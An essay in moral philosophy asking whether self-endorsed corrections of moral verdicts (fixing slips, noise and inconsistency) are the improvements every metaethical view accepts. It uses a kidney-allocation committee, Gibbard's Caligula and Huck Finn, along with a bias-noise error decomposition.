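# Self-endorsed corrections as the shared core of better moral judgment

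## Mistakes a judge can recognize as its own

A moral judgment is a verdict on what someone ought to do, who deserves what, or whether an act was right or wrong. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what such verdicts are and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers have never agreed on the answers, but people still correct their moral judgments. A juror who misheard a date, or a parent who punished the wrong child, needs no theory of moral truth to see that something went wrong. A judge (any person, body or system that gives moral verdicts on cases) can fail by its own standards. It is an open question whether corrections of such failures are the only changes to moral judgment that count as improvements under every metaethical view, and the answer depends a good deal on how such corrections are defined.

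### One file, two scores

Suppose a member of a hospital committee scores patients for a scarce kidney from 0 to 100 and shortlists those above 60. One morning the member gives a file 64. Late one evening some weeks later, the member reads the same file without recognizing it and gives it 55, which takes the patient off the shortlist.

The scores and the cut-off are made up for the arithmetic, but such committees exist. According to *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees*, formulas settle much of the ranking in transplant medicine, but a committee, typically of physicians, nurses and social workers, first decides who is eligible for an organ. Its members interpret the same information differently, depending on their background and beliefs. Two members who disagree about a patient may therefore both be judging as they intend to, but it is stranger for one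 member to disagree with himself or herself.

The member could have scored the patient lower in the evening than in the morning for several reasons. The member may have made a slip, misreading the patient's age as 74 instead of 47 and marking the patient down for the few years a transplant would add. Rereading the page would correct this. Or the member may have been inattentive, believing nothing false but skimming past the line about two young children, which would normally have added several points. Or the member may have taken in every line but scored every file a few points lower that evening because of tiredness or a foul mood after a bad meeting.

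Sometimes neither reading looks wrong by itself. An hour before scoring this file at 55, the member forgave another patient a string of missed dialysis appointments, then held the same number against this patient without noticing the inconsistency. Missing information can also make judgments inconsistent. If the file does not record why the patient missed the appointments, the member might assume illness in the morning and carelessness in the evening. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of how people allocate kidneys, notes that people who lack a piece of information may make different assumptions about it at different times.

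Finally, the member may have changed their mind about what matters. In the morning, the patient's ability to return to work earned nine points. By evening, the member thought a person's usefulness to an employer should not affect who gets a kidney.

That last change can be hard to tell from the others even when the person is thinking aloud. One participant in the interview study said that working hours after the transplant should not matter, but later, when comparing a particular pair of patients, began to use them as a sign of quality of life. The participant's view of what matters may have changed, or quality of life may have mattered to them all along and they had only just seen that working hours are evidence of it. These changes are even harder to tell apart from verdicts alone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through at least three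 sessions of choices between kidney patients and found that some relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. People would show that pattern if they were getting tired, but also if they were gradually working out what they care about.

There is some evidence that wrong clicks people catch at once account for little of the inconsistency in moral judgments. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, the answers changed roughly 10 to 18% of the time. In the larger of their two studies, a window after each choice showed participants which patient was about to receive the kidney and let them go back. They did so in under 2% of trials. The window would not have exposed a misread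 age or a bad mood, though, because a judgment based on either feels right at the time.

### Standards and corrections

A judge's standards are the principles, weights and concerns it uses to assess cases and its own verdicts. The committee member's standards include the weight given to years of life gained, concern for dependent children, and the conviction that similar files deserve similar scores. A self-endorsed correction is a change of verdict that the judge's standards support, so the judge would accept it as fixing a mistake. The committee member makes such a correction by rereading the age and moving the score from 55 back up. A revision of standards, such as deciding that employment should not count, changes the standards themselves rather than how well the judge applies them.

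The idea that people can be wrong by their own standards has a famous precedent in decision theory. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's answers broke an axiom of the theory of rational choice he had come to present. Savage later reversed one of the preferences and wrote of having "corrected an error". *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs the episode step by step. Savage granted that in one sense preferences cannot be errors, because they are subjective, but held that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". His illustration, quoted in The Big Questions' *the noble savage* (2010), is a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order it with a radio, for $2,228.41, because the difference seems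 trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The man is judging one of his inclinations by another that he trusts more, not by anyone else's taste.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested the idea in an experiment. Subjects first reported, with incentives to answer truthfully, which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose among lotteries and could reconsider choices that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised the choice to fit the axiom, rather than revising their standards by giving up the axiom. These choices were about money, so the result applies to moral verdicts only by analogy, but it shows that people will treat some of their own choices as mistakes without anyone telling them what to want.

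Unnoticed inconsistency fits the definition less neatly than slips do. Dietrich and his co-authors describe a person who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the person's real preferences are consistent, at least one of the three choices has to change, but the cycle doesn't show which. The committee member is in the same position with the two patients who missed appointments. The two verdicts together violate the standard "like files deserve like scores", and the member could satisfy it by being harsher to the first patient or kinder to the second. The member can choose between these only by using other standards they hold, and those may not settle the question.

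A judge's faithfulness is how closely its verdicts match its own standards, and its accuracy is how closely they match the moral truth, if there is one independent of the judge. A self-endorsed correction of an error caused by a slip or a mood makes the judge more faithful. Whether it also makes the judge more accurate depends on how good the judge's standards were.

### The size of an error

A little notation makes faithfulness measurable. Let J be the score the member gives on some occasion, and s the score the member's standards yield on careful review of the file. Then

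J = s + d,

where d is the performance error: the part of the verdict that comes from attention, memory, tiredness, mood and the like. (The term comes from linguistics, which separates the rules a speaker has mastered from the speaker's use of them on an occasion.) Slips, inattention and fatigue all go into d. A revision of standards changes s. A new fact also changes s, because there is now a different file to review, but it leaves the standards as they were, and the member would accept the new score as a correction. With an inconsistency, at least one of the clashing verdicts contains some d, unless the standards themselves conflict, in which case there is no single s to speak of.

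Over many readings d has an average, δ, and a spread around that average, σ (its standard deviation). The average is the systematic slip, the error that keeps pushing the same way. The spread is the noise. Write d = δ + e, where e is whatever is left over on each occasion, so that e averages zero and e² averages σ². The squared error by the member's own standards is then

(J − s)² = d² = δ² + 2δe + e².

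Take the average over many readings. The middle term vanishes, because e averages zero, and what remains is

average of (J − s)² = δ² + σ².

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the same identity, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, and calls it "completely trivial" and extremely important. He was thinking of insurance underwriters whose assessments of the same thing differed widely. Here the spread is within one judge, and s replaces the true value.

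Suppose careful review would give the patient's file a score of 62. Suppose also that the member reads it in the morning half the time, always scoring it 64, and late in the evening the other half, always scoring it 55. The errors are +2 and −7, which average −2.5, so δ² = 6.25. Each error is 4.5 away from that average, so σ² = 20.25. The sum is 26.5, which equals the average of the squared errors, (4 + 49)/2.

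Removing only the noise would make the decision about this patient worse, even though noise is more than three quarters of that total and a committee that wanted more faithful scores might address it first. If the member became perfectly steady and nothing else changed, the file would score 59.5 every time. The squared error would fall from 26.5 to 6.25, but the patient, who belongs on the shortlist by the member's own standards, would go from reaching it half the time to never reaching it. Squared error is a sensible measure of how far scores stray, but a cut-off can turn a small steady error into a wrong decision every time.

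The division between δ and σ also depends on which readings we average. If we average only evening readings, the error is all systematic, because the member is always seven points too harsh in the evening. If we include morning readings, much of the effect of the same tiredness appears as spread. σ is also easier to estimate than δ. Anyone who has the scores 64 and 55 can calculate how far they lie from their average without knowing s, but estimating δ requires knowing what the member would conclude on careful review.

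### What the metaethical views hold

This arithmetic doesn't involve moral truth, but accuracy does, and the views differ on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses "moral realism" for the view that moral facts exist objectively, much as a diamond is made of carbon whatever people believe about it. On this view, a rested, attentive and perfectly steady committee member could still be wrong about who should get the kidney.

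Expressivists think that a moral verdict expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A. J. Ayer, who held an early related view, likened saying "stealing money is wrong" to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. In his quasi-realism, the philosopher Simon Blackburn starts from the same attitudes and tries to justify calling moral claims true or false. A quasi-realist on the committee can say "I was wrong about that patient" and mean it, without assuming that there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in.

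The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that whatever normative truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. In Sharon Street's version, which Schwartz and Velasco quote, a normative claim is true if it follows "from within the practical point of view", roughly the standpoint of someone who already values things.

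Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group, so "this patient should come first" might be true for one committee member and false for another. The opposite of relativism is absolutism, not realism as people often assume, because it could be an objective fact that different duties bind different groups.

Error theorists think that moral verdicts aim at truth but that none are true, because nothing has the properties they ascribe. J. L. Mackie, who coined the name in 1977, thought that ordinary moral talk presupposes objective demands on conduct, and denied that any exist.

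Philosophers are far from consensus on these matters. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Of those who answered, 62.1% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26.1% toward anti-realism. A finer question, which fewer of them answered, also divided the realists. On that question, 31.6% favoured naturalist realism, on which moral facts belong to the world that science describes, and 26.6% favoured non-naturalism. Constructivism drew 20.8%, expressivism 10.6% and error theory 5.3%, and respondents could endorse more than one view. An account of better moral judgment that presupposes one of these five positions will fail to persuade most philosophers.

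### The shared-core claim

The shared-core claim is that the improvements in moral judging accepted by every metaethical view are all self-endorsed corrections. A realist and an expressivist on the hospital committee can agree that the evening's 55 was a mistake, and that a colleague who stops making such mistakes has become a better judge, without first agreeing on whether there is a fact about which patient ought to have the kidney. People could therefore establish that a judge had improved, and even by how much, without settling the dispute over moral truth. But the shared core may not help the same two members at all when they argue over whether employment should count.

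Strictly, the claim only limits which changes can count as improvements on every view. It would be false if some change counted as an improvement on every view but the committee member, after careful review and by his or her own standards, would still refuse it. For the claim to be of much use, self-endorsed corrections must also count as improvements on every view. That is far from obvious for a view on which every moral verdict is untrue, including both the 62 and the 55.

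## Why rival metaethical views accept these corrections

To show that self-endorsed corrections are what the metaethical views agree on, someone has to establish two claims:

(W) Every metaethical view counts self-endorsed corrections as improvements.

(S) Every improvement that all the views accept is a self-endorsed correction.

W is the claim that every self-endorsed correction counts as an improvement on every metaethical view. S, the shared-core claim, is that any change that counts as an improvement on all these views is a self-endorsed correction. A single view on which only self-endorsed corrections count as improvements would prove S, whatever the other views allow, because a change that counts on all views must count on that one. W takes more work to prove because it requires checking every view, and one exception refutes it.

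### Mistakes on one's own terms

Street's constructivism is the best candidate for proving S by itself. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons, and that no outside standard applies. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes her as saying of such a person that "any mistakes she makes will, in the end, be on her own terms."

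Street imagines a creature that values only its own survival and comes upon a poisonous plant. The creature has a reason to leave the plant alone, even though it doesn't know the plant is poisonous. Another creature, which values only its own death, has a reason to eat the same plant. It makes no mistake in valuing death, because it has no other value to count against it. People have many values, so they can also go wrong by holding one that the rest oppose. Someone with a fatal peanut allergy may not know that a bowl of chili contains peanuts, and may think she has conclusive reason both to eat it and to live a long life. Street gives priority to the judgment that is more deeply the person's own, meaning the one she holds more strongly and that is more central to her other values.

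The committee member who misreads 47 as 74 is in the same position as the creature with the plant. The 55 the member gave while tired is also a mistake, because the member's other judgments don't support it. Even dropping the weight on employment can correct a mistake, if deeper convictions the member already held counted against that weight. If nothing the member held counted against it, Street has no grounds for calling the change an improvement. Her I(v) therefore looks very much like C.

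A seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), identifies a step in Street's reasoning that a realist can reject. Suppose Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, and a plane is the only way. By Ann's own lights, she has a reason to board a plane. Street concludes that Ann really has this reason. The handout objects that this last step needs a substantive assumption about what makes reasons real, because the same step fails when the judgment is about somebody else. If Ann thinks that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, then by Ann's lights Ben has a reason to board a plane, but Ben may have no such reason. The objection is serious for constructivism, but W doesn't depend on the disputed step, because faithfulness requires only what follows by Ann's own lights, and everyone can agree on that.

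Constructivists have more trouble when a judge's standards do not settle a question. In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a diner judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also the salad over the soup. She holds both judgments weakly, and no deeper value decides between them. According to the paper, Street has to deny that the diner has any reason for either dish, which is hard to believe when both are cheap and nutritious. The committee member's two verdicts on missed appointments could be like this. But if the member's standards favour neither way of removing the inconsistency, neither is a self-endorsed correction, and W does not cover the case.

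Greif objects instead that nothing in Street's theory distinguishes underrating something you value from no longer valuing it. For example, Alex knows that he values his health and his plans for old age more than smoking, but he says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He could be doing either. If Greif is right, constructivists can accept W and still be unable to say which changes it covers.

Greif also argues that Street's view is a form of relativism, since on her account reasons vary with a person's standpoint. For a relativist who ties moral truth to the individual, W and S hold for the same reasons as on Street's view. If moral truth depends on a group's code instead, W is less secure. A member who privately rejects the hospital's rule on employment might, when tired, happen to score a file closer to the hospital's code than to their own standards, and correcting the slip would then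 make the score less accurate.

### What Blackburn admires

Expressivists have to explain how an attitude can be mistaken. Bex-Priestley (2018) points out in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* that someone who wants the cat to be on the mat when it isn't has an unsatisfied desire but hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Blackburn's answer, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), starts from the qualities he admires in people who judge: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it "would be unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. When he thinks one of his moral opinions may be wrong, he is thinking he might give it up if he improved in these ways.

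On this account, an error is something that improving changes would remove, and the judge's own admiration settles which changes are improving. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, makes the idea exact. A moral outlook includes judgments about how one ought to form moral judgments, for instance that better-informed ones are better. Write x >ᵧ y when outlook x is better than outlook y by y's own lights. Then x is accessible from y, written x > y, if

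x >ᵧ y, or there is an outlook z such that z >ᵧ y and x > z.

A chain of steps leads from y to x, and each step improves the outlook it changes by that outlook's own standards. A moral opinion is stable if the judge holds it now and every accessible outlook also contains it.

A committee member who accepts this account will count any self-endorsed correction of their own verdicts as an improvement, along with other things, so W holds in the first person. The member's standards for judging can also change along the chain, so a long enough series of approved steps may end in standards that the member would have rejected at the start. When assessing a colleague, though, the member judges what counts as an improvement by what the member admires, not by what the colleague admires. An expressivist therefore has no general reason to welcome everyone else's self-endorsed corrections.

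### Truth out of reach, or nowhere

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes minimal moral realism, which denies only noncognitivism (roughly, expressivism) and error theory, from robust realism, which adds that moral facts are objective. Street could count as a minimal realist. Robust realists can't accept W on her grounds, because they don't think a judge's standards make anything true. To accept W, they have to hold that the standards are some guide to the truth. On their view, if 62 is a better score than 55, that is because the member's concern for years of life and for dependent children responds to things that really matter.

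Street's Darwinian dilemma, which Guardo sets out in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, is a well-known argument against that premise. Natural selection strongly influenced what human beings value. If selection had no relation to the independent moral truths, our values would match them only by chance. The alternative is that selection favoured people who could perceive those truths, but Street thinks this scientific hypothesis loses to a simpler one, on which certain values led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce. She concludes that we should give up realism. A realist who instead accepted that the match is due to chance would have no reason to expect a more faithful judge to be more accurate, and would have to reject W. Most realists trust their considered moral convictions far more than that, and for them W holds to the extent that this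 trust extends to the judge in question.

The problem is deeper for error theorists. On the universal version of their theory, described in *Ethics Without Errors* (Dines 2023), it is not even true that torturing babies for fun is wrong. The philosopher Richard Joyce, whose argument Dines takes as a model, looks for a commitment essential to a way of talking, then argues that nothing in the world satisfies it. One of his examples is *tapu*, a Polynesian notion of forbiddenness that involves pollution spread by contact and removable by ritual. If there is no such pollution, an expert who retracts a hasty verdict that a bowl is tapu has not learned which bowls to avoid. Joyce thinks moral obligation is in the same position.

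An error theorist can still count the move from 55 to 62 as an improvement, but not because 62 is closer to what the patient deserves. Part of the gain is ordinary factual truth, since the patient is 47, and part is consistency between files. The corrected scores also better serve aims the member presumably has, such as sending kidneys where they add the most years of life. Whether this is enough for W depends on what error theorists want to do with moral talk, a question philosophers call the "Now What?" problem. Substitutionalists want to replace moral talk with something free of the error, and most of these corrections would carry over to the replacement. Abolitionists want to drop moral talk altogether, and may see no more point in improving a moral judge than in training a better judge of tapu.

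Dines argues that both proposals fit badly with the reasons for holding an error theory, and that people can't do without some ethical point of view, so the universal theory must be false. This section needs just the more modest conclusion that error theorists can accept W only if "improvement" means consistency, usefulness or fit with the judge's aims.

### Errors that no endorsed change would remove

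Blackburn's account invites the question whether someone could be wrong about morality in a way that no improvement would reveal. Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that a quasi-realist has to answer "other people could, but I couldn't". He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead the believer to abandon it. A fundamental error is a belief that is stable and mistaken. The argument, which Bex-Priestley quotes at length, runs as follows:

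1. A moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it. (This is Blackburn's account.)
2. If a belief of mine is stable, no improving change would lead me to abandon it.
3. So I know, before looking at any evidence, that none of my moral beliefs is fundamentally mistaken.
4. Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
5. There is no kind of moral error that others are open to and that I can know in advance I am safe from.

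Claims 3, 4 and 5 can't all be true. Blackburn can hardly give up 5, since he introduced the charge of smugness himself.

Blackburn replied in 2009 by attacking premise 2. Egan defined stability by the changes a believer would *regard* as improvements, but premise 2 is about changes that *are* improvements. A belief might survive every change its owner would regard as an improvement and still be abandoned after a real one. The distinction is sound, but Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not said what state of mind "I might be stably mistaken" expresses. According to expressivists, when I call a change an improvement, I express approval of it. It is hard to see how I could approve of a change while thinking that I don't approve of it.

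Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, avoids the contradiction by reading stability step by step, so that the believer must endorse each change when it happens, and by separating what *would* happen from what *could*. Ridge is confident that if he drops his pen it will fall, but he hasn't entirely ruled out that a fairy will hold it up. In the same way, he can believe that no improvement would overturn his view that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and still allow that one might. The contradiction remains only for someone certain that no improvement could overturn the view. Ridge thinks this certainty is smug whether or not the person is an expressivist. He can't share it, because able philosophers defend the error theory, and if they are right, nothing is good as an end.

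Bex-Priestley answers that nobody needs to be certain of anything for the problem to arise. One of my judgments may be stable without my knowing it, and an expressivist who thinks about that possibility has to accept a conditional:

Necessarily, if my judgment is stable, then it is true.

To deny this, I would have to approve of a course of changes, believe the judgment might not survive it, and also believe the judgment must survive every change I approve of. No realist would accept the conditional. Ridge had considered a similar point about a future self who becomes certain of something, and replied that he can criticize that self by his present standards. But that reply doesn't help with a judgment that is already stable by his present standards, so Bex-Priestley seems to have the stronger argument here.

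Philosophers disagree about how much this should worry an expressivist. Bex-Priestley accepts the immunity and finds it harmless, since people can still doubt each of their particular opinions. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice in conversations between people who disagree and have to live together. He argues that expressivists can ask the same humility of themselves as of others if they follow Allan Gibbard in claiming only a modest objectivity for morals. Gamester finds the earlier replies inadequate and holds that when two reasonable outlooks conflict fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is right.

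These replies still don't let expressivists allow for every error that realists can. A realist on the committee can believe that, while rested, informed and consistent, she may be wrong about employment in a way that nothing she would ever accept could reveal. She would count a change that removed such an error as an improvement, even though she would refuse it at every step. So on realism, I(v) includes changes that lie outside C. Expressivists can believe only that other people make such errors, and Street can't believe in them at all.

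### Caligula with no inconsistencies

The standard test case is Gibbard's 1999 example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims solely to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has his facts right and his values don't conflict. Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture. Guardo explains that Christine Korsgaard's Kantian constructivism rules him out. On her view, some moral judgments hold from the standpoint of anyone who values anything, so a cruel Caligula would have to be wrong by his own standards.

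If Street is right that he is possible, he could change in at least two ways. He might misread a list and let a prisoner go, then reread it and have the prisoner brought back. Or a blow to the head might make him merciful, although nothing in his standards supported the change.

| View | He corrects the misreading | The blow makes him merciful |
|---|---|---|
| Street's constructivism | Improvement | Not an improvement |
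| Relativism about individuals | Improvement | Not an improvement |
| Realism | His verdict gets worse | Improvement |
| Expressivism, for an onlooker who abhors him | His verdict gets worse | Improvement |
| Error theory | Serves his aims; no verdict becomes true | Serves nearly everyone else's aims; no verdict becomes true |

Caligula's corrected misreading is an exception to W. Realists and most expressivists can agree that he applies his standards better after rereading the list, but they have no reason to call him a better moral judge. W still holds if we add a condition. If a view allows that a judge can be wrong by standards other than the judge's own, it supports the judge's corrections only when the judge's own standards are tolerable according to that view. The committee member easily meets this condition.

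S survives only because Street and the relativists deny that the merciful Caligula has improved. Realists and expressivists both welcome him, and error theorists may well find him more useful to have around, so without Street and the relativists the blow to the head would be a counterexample to S. An expressivist could also deny the improvement by making moral truth relative. Bex-Priestley considers this option but is unwilling to take it when Caligula calls torture right. Greif objects to Street's view because it implies that her Caligula acts rightly. Anyone who rejects her view and relativism for that reason also gives up the simplest argument for S. About a fifth of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured some form of constructivism, which is too many to leave out of an account of what every view accepts, though the survey did not measure how many of them side with Street rather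 than Korsgaard.

### Facts, imagination and experience

Blackburn's list of admirable qualities suggests other improvements that every view might accept, whether or not the judge's own standards support them. Any such improvement would be a counterexample to S.

Factual information looks like the safest of these corrections, though the views don't all accept that more information makes for better judging. Street's view includes factual correction, because the creature's reason to avoid the poisonous plant depends on what the plant is, not on what the creature believes about it. When the committee member learns that a patient missed appointments because of a stay in another hospital, the new score is a correction on any view that allows corrections. It counts as one because the member already thinks that the reason for a missed appointment matters. A member who thinks that a criminal record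 should play no part in the decision may refuse to read one, for fear that it will influence the score, while someone who believes that kidneys should go to the deserving would want the member to read it.

Someone can reject a correction even when she agrees that the fact behind it would be relevant. Guardo describes Shannon, who usually believes what the evidence makes likely but thinks people shouldn't draw conclusions that would make them severely depressed. Suppose Shannon sits on the committee and agrees that a patient's chances of survival should affect the score, but won't accept a grim prognosis because it would make her severely depressed. If the prognosis is right, a realist would consider a lower score better, and so would an expressivist who admires information. Street would have to call the lower score correct by Shannon's own standard about survival, and an error theorist can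 at least say that it rests on a true belief. Yet Shannon would refuse to lower the score, and her own standards for belief support her refusal.

Shannon's case comes closest to being a counterexample to S. Her standards for cases support the lower score, but her standards for belief keep her from seeing this. The change is therefore self-endorsed only if her standards for cases take priority, which depends on the conditions under which a judge's acceptance counts. Guardo points out that real people are not much like Shannon, and almost everyone on a hospital committee will accept that a prognosis supported by good evidence should affect the score. But S applies to every possible judge, including Shannon.

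Vivid imagination is less widely accepted. Picturing a week of dialysis may teach a committee member how exhausting it is, which is useful information if the member's standards give weight to exhaustion. But the picture can also sway the member just by being vivid. Someone who imagines one patient's children in detail and another's hardly at all may favor the first patient more than any standard supports, and a judge who prizes detachment will see that as interference. Blackburn admires imagination, but he doesn't claim that everyone must. Admiring a quality also doesn't mean wanting as much of it as possible. Bex-Priestley invents an ideal observer, Irene, who scores 97 for sensitivity and 99 for information. For someone who admires exactly that combination, an observer who scored 99 for sensitivity would be too sensitive.

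Judges also disagree about wider experience. Lenman mentions someone who respects a moral opinion only if it would survive great suffering. For that judge, living through a serious illness is a fair test of an opinion about who should get a kidney. Another judge might trust the opinion less afterwards, believing that pain and fear distort judgment. Both may learn from the illness what it is like to wait for a transplant, and both can use that knowledge under the standards they already have. They disagree about the change in what they care about. A judge's standards may not support that change, just as they may not support impartiality, which some judges reject.

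Greif describes a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. In the relevant version of the case, he learned no relevant new facts about the people he hated, and nothing else he valued at the time counted decisively against his racism. Realists, and anyone who shares his present values, will say that he became a better judge. On Street's view, he had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan when he joined, so his regret is mistaken and his conversion corrected nothing by the standards he held then.

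## When a more faithful judge gives worse verdicts

W is the claim that every metaethical view counts self-endorsed corrections as improvements. Restricting it to judges with tolerable standards is a larger concession than it may seem. Few real judges resemble Caligula, but kind and honest people have accepted terrible standards because everyone around them did. When such a person fails to follow those standards, they may act better than usual, and correcting the lapse does harm.

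### Huck and the slave hunters

The usual example comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling by raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near free territory, Huck grows miserable with guilt. He believes that helping a slave escape is stealing, and that Miss Watson never did him any harm. Jim even plans to have his children stolen if their owner won't sell them. Huck decides to turn Jim in, feels better, and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Then two men hunting runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says "He's white" and returns to the raft sure that he has done wrong.

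*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) brought the episode into moral philosophy. Bennett sees a conflict between Huck's principles and his sympathy, meaning any fellow-feeling, such as pity. Every reason Huck gives himself favors turning Jim in, and all that opposes them is a feeling he takes for weakness. By the principles Huck accepts, lying to protect Jim is a failure of nerve, and if he had followed them more faithfully, he would have sent Jim back to slavery.

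Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Bennett thinks Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but overrode it out of a sense of duty. Holton disputes this in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. In the speech Bennett relies on, Himmler also told his officers to be decent to people of their own blood and to no one else, and Holton finds no evidence that he ever felt sympathy for the people he killed. Bennett takes Himmler's stomach pains as a sign of inner conflict, but Himmler already had them in 1928. If Holton is right, Himmler had no lapses into sympathy to correct. But Bennett's version of Himmler is still a possible person, and W is a claim about every possible judge.

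Arpaly reads Huck differently in *Moral Worth*. She thinks that while travelling with Jim, Huck takes in evidence that Jim is a person much like himself, and once, to his own surprise, he apologizes to him. Huck never thinks this evidence through, but it makes him reluctant to betray Jim. He therefore acts on the fact that makes the betrayal wrong, without knowing it. If he were merely squeamish, Arpaly thinks, he would be a racist boy who did something good by accident.

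Philosophers have mostly argued about whether Huck deserves praise. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right, while *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects the argument that Huck earns no praise because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim. W concerns the quality of verdicts rather than the credit for them, but the choice between Bennett's and Arpaly's readings still matters for it. Greater faithfulness would have deprived Huck of a lucky lapse on Bennett's reading, and of a source of moral insight better than his principles on Arpaly's.

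### Steadier and more often wrong

Let t be the true value of an act, positive if the act is permissible and negative if it is wrong. Shielding Jim is permissible, so let t = +1. Suppose Huck's standards are the principles he has learned, and they give the act a value of s = −1. His score on any occasion is J = s + δ + e, where δ is the systematic slip and e is noise with spread σ, and he judges the act permissible when J is above 0.

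With noise alone (δ = 0) and σ = 2, e exceeds 1 about 31% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. J is then above 0, and Huck judges correctly. Without the noise, J is always −1 and he is never right.

His squared error falls all the same. Measured from the truth, the error on each occasion is

J − t = (s − t) + δ + e.

Write b for s − t, the error in the standards themselves. Because e averages zero,

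average of (J − t)² = (b + δ)² + σ².

Here b = −2, so the mean squared error is 4 + 4 = 8 for the noisy Huck and 4 for the noiseless Huck. Some of the noisy Huck's scores are far too low, and squaring gives those large errors extra weight. But Huck's answer, like a place on the kidney shortlist, depends only on which side of the cut-off the score falls, so how severely Huck condemns the lie makes no difference to Jim.

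Now suppose that affection for Jim always raises the score by a point, so δ = +1 and partly cancels the bad standard. J averages 0, Huck is right half the time, and his squared error is (−2 + 1)² + 4 = 5. If he then learns to discount the affection, his squared error rises to 8.

| Huck's scores contain | Squared error from his own standards | Squared error from the truth | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
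| Slip and noise | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Noise only | 4 | 8 | 31% |
| Slip only | 1 | 1 | Always exactly on the cut-off |
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 0% |

If Huck removes the slip and then the noise, each step makes him more faithful but right less often. In general, removing noise never raises squared error, because σ² can't be negative. Removing a systematic slip raises squared error exactly when the slip pushes against the error in the standards and is less than twice as large as that error. But removing either the slip or the noise can lower the share of right verdicts.

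In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says that reducing either noise or bias improves overall accuracy. For squared error, that is correct if "bias" means the whole of b + δ, but removing δ alone may make the total larger. Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, makes the same point with an overconfident friend. Teaching him modesty may leave him worse off if he has other biases, for instance if his confidence was making up for a lack of willpower. Besharov also shows that correcting every known bias can make decisions better or worse when others remain unknown. This applies to a judge who can't see what is wrong with their own standards.

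Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives a general form of the result about right and wrong verdicts. It covers programs that learn to sort examples into classes and whose verdicts vary with their training data. When there are two classes, this variation adds mistakes on examples where the program's most frequent verdict is right and removes mistakes where that verdict is wrong, so a program's verdicts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

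### Is Huck's sympathy a slip?

A judge's standards include concerns as well as principles, and Jim may be one of Huck's concerns. If so, the arithmetic wrongly counts Huck's feeling for Jim as a departure from his standards. Holton thinks the pull toward Jim already seems moral to Huck. When Twain read the episode to audiences, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. In an introduction to the reading, Twain wrote that in a moral emergency "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Huck had also promised Jim not to tell, though Bennett suspects that promises to slaves did not count in Huck's morality. Clarke (2020) notes in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience* that Huck strongly disapproves of sales that separate slave families, and Miss Watson had been planning to sell Jim away from his family.

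If all this belongs to Huck's standards, they conflict, and there is no single s that the lie departs from. Turning Jim in would then not clearly be a self-endorsed correction, and the example would not refute W.

If Huck's concern for Jim counts as one of his standards, his concern for the man who owns Jim's children has as good a claim, though nobody would want to defend it. Clarke points out that Huck feels sorry for this man, whom he doesn't know, and expresses no sympathy for the children. Late in the novel, when Jim is a prisoner, Huck spends three weeks helping his friend Tom Sawyer turn the rescue into a game. He shows no concern when rats bite Jim or when Jim damages his teeth on metal the boys have hidden in his food.

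This reply also doesn't help with a judge who has no kind feelings to take into account. Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saved will feel no pity for them. As Bennett describes him, Edwards had no feeling or belief that would have supported a more merciful verdict.

### Better in one respect

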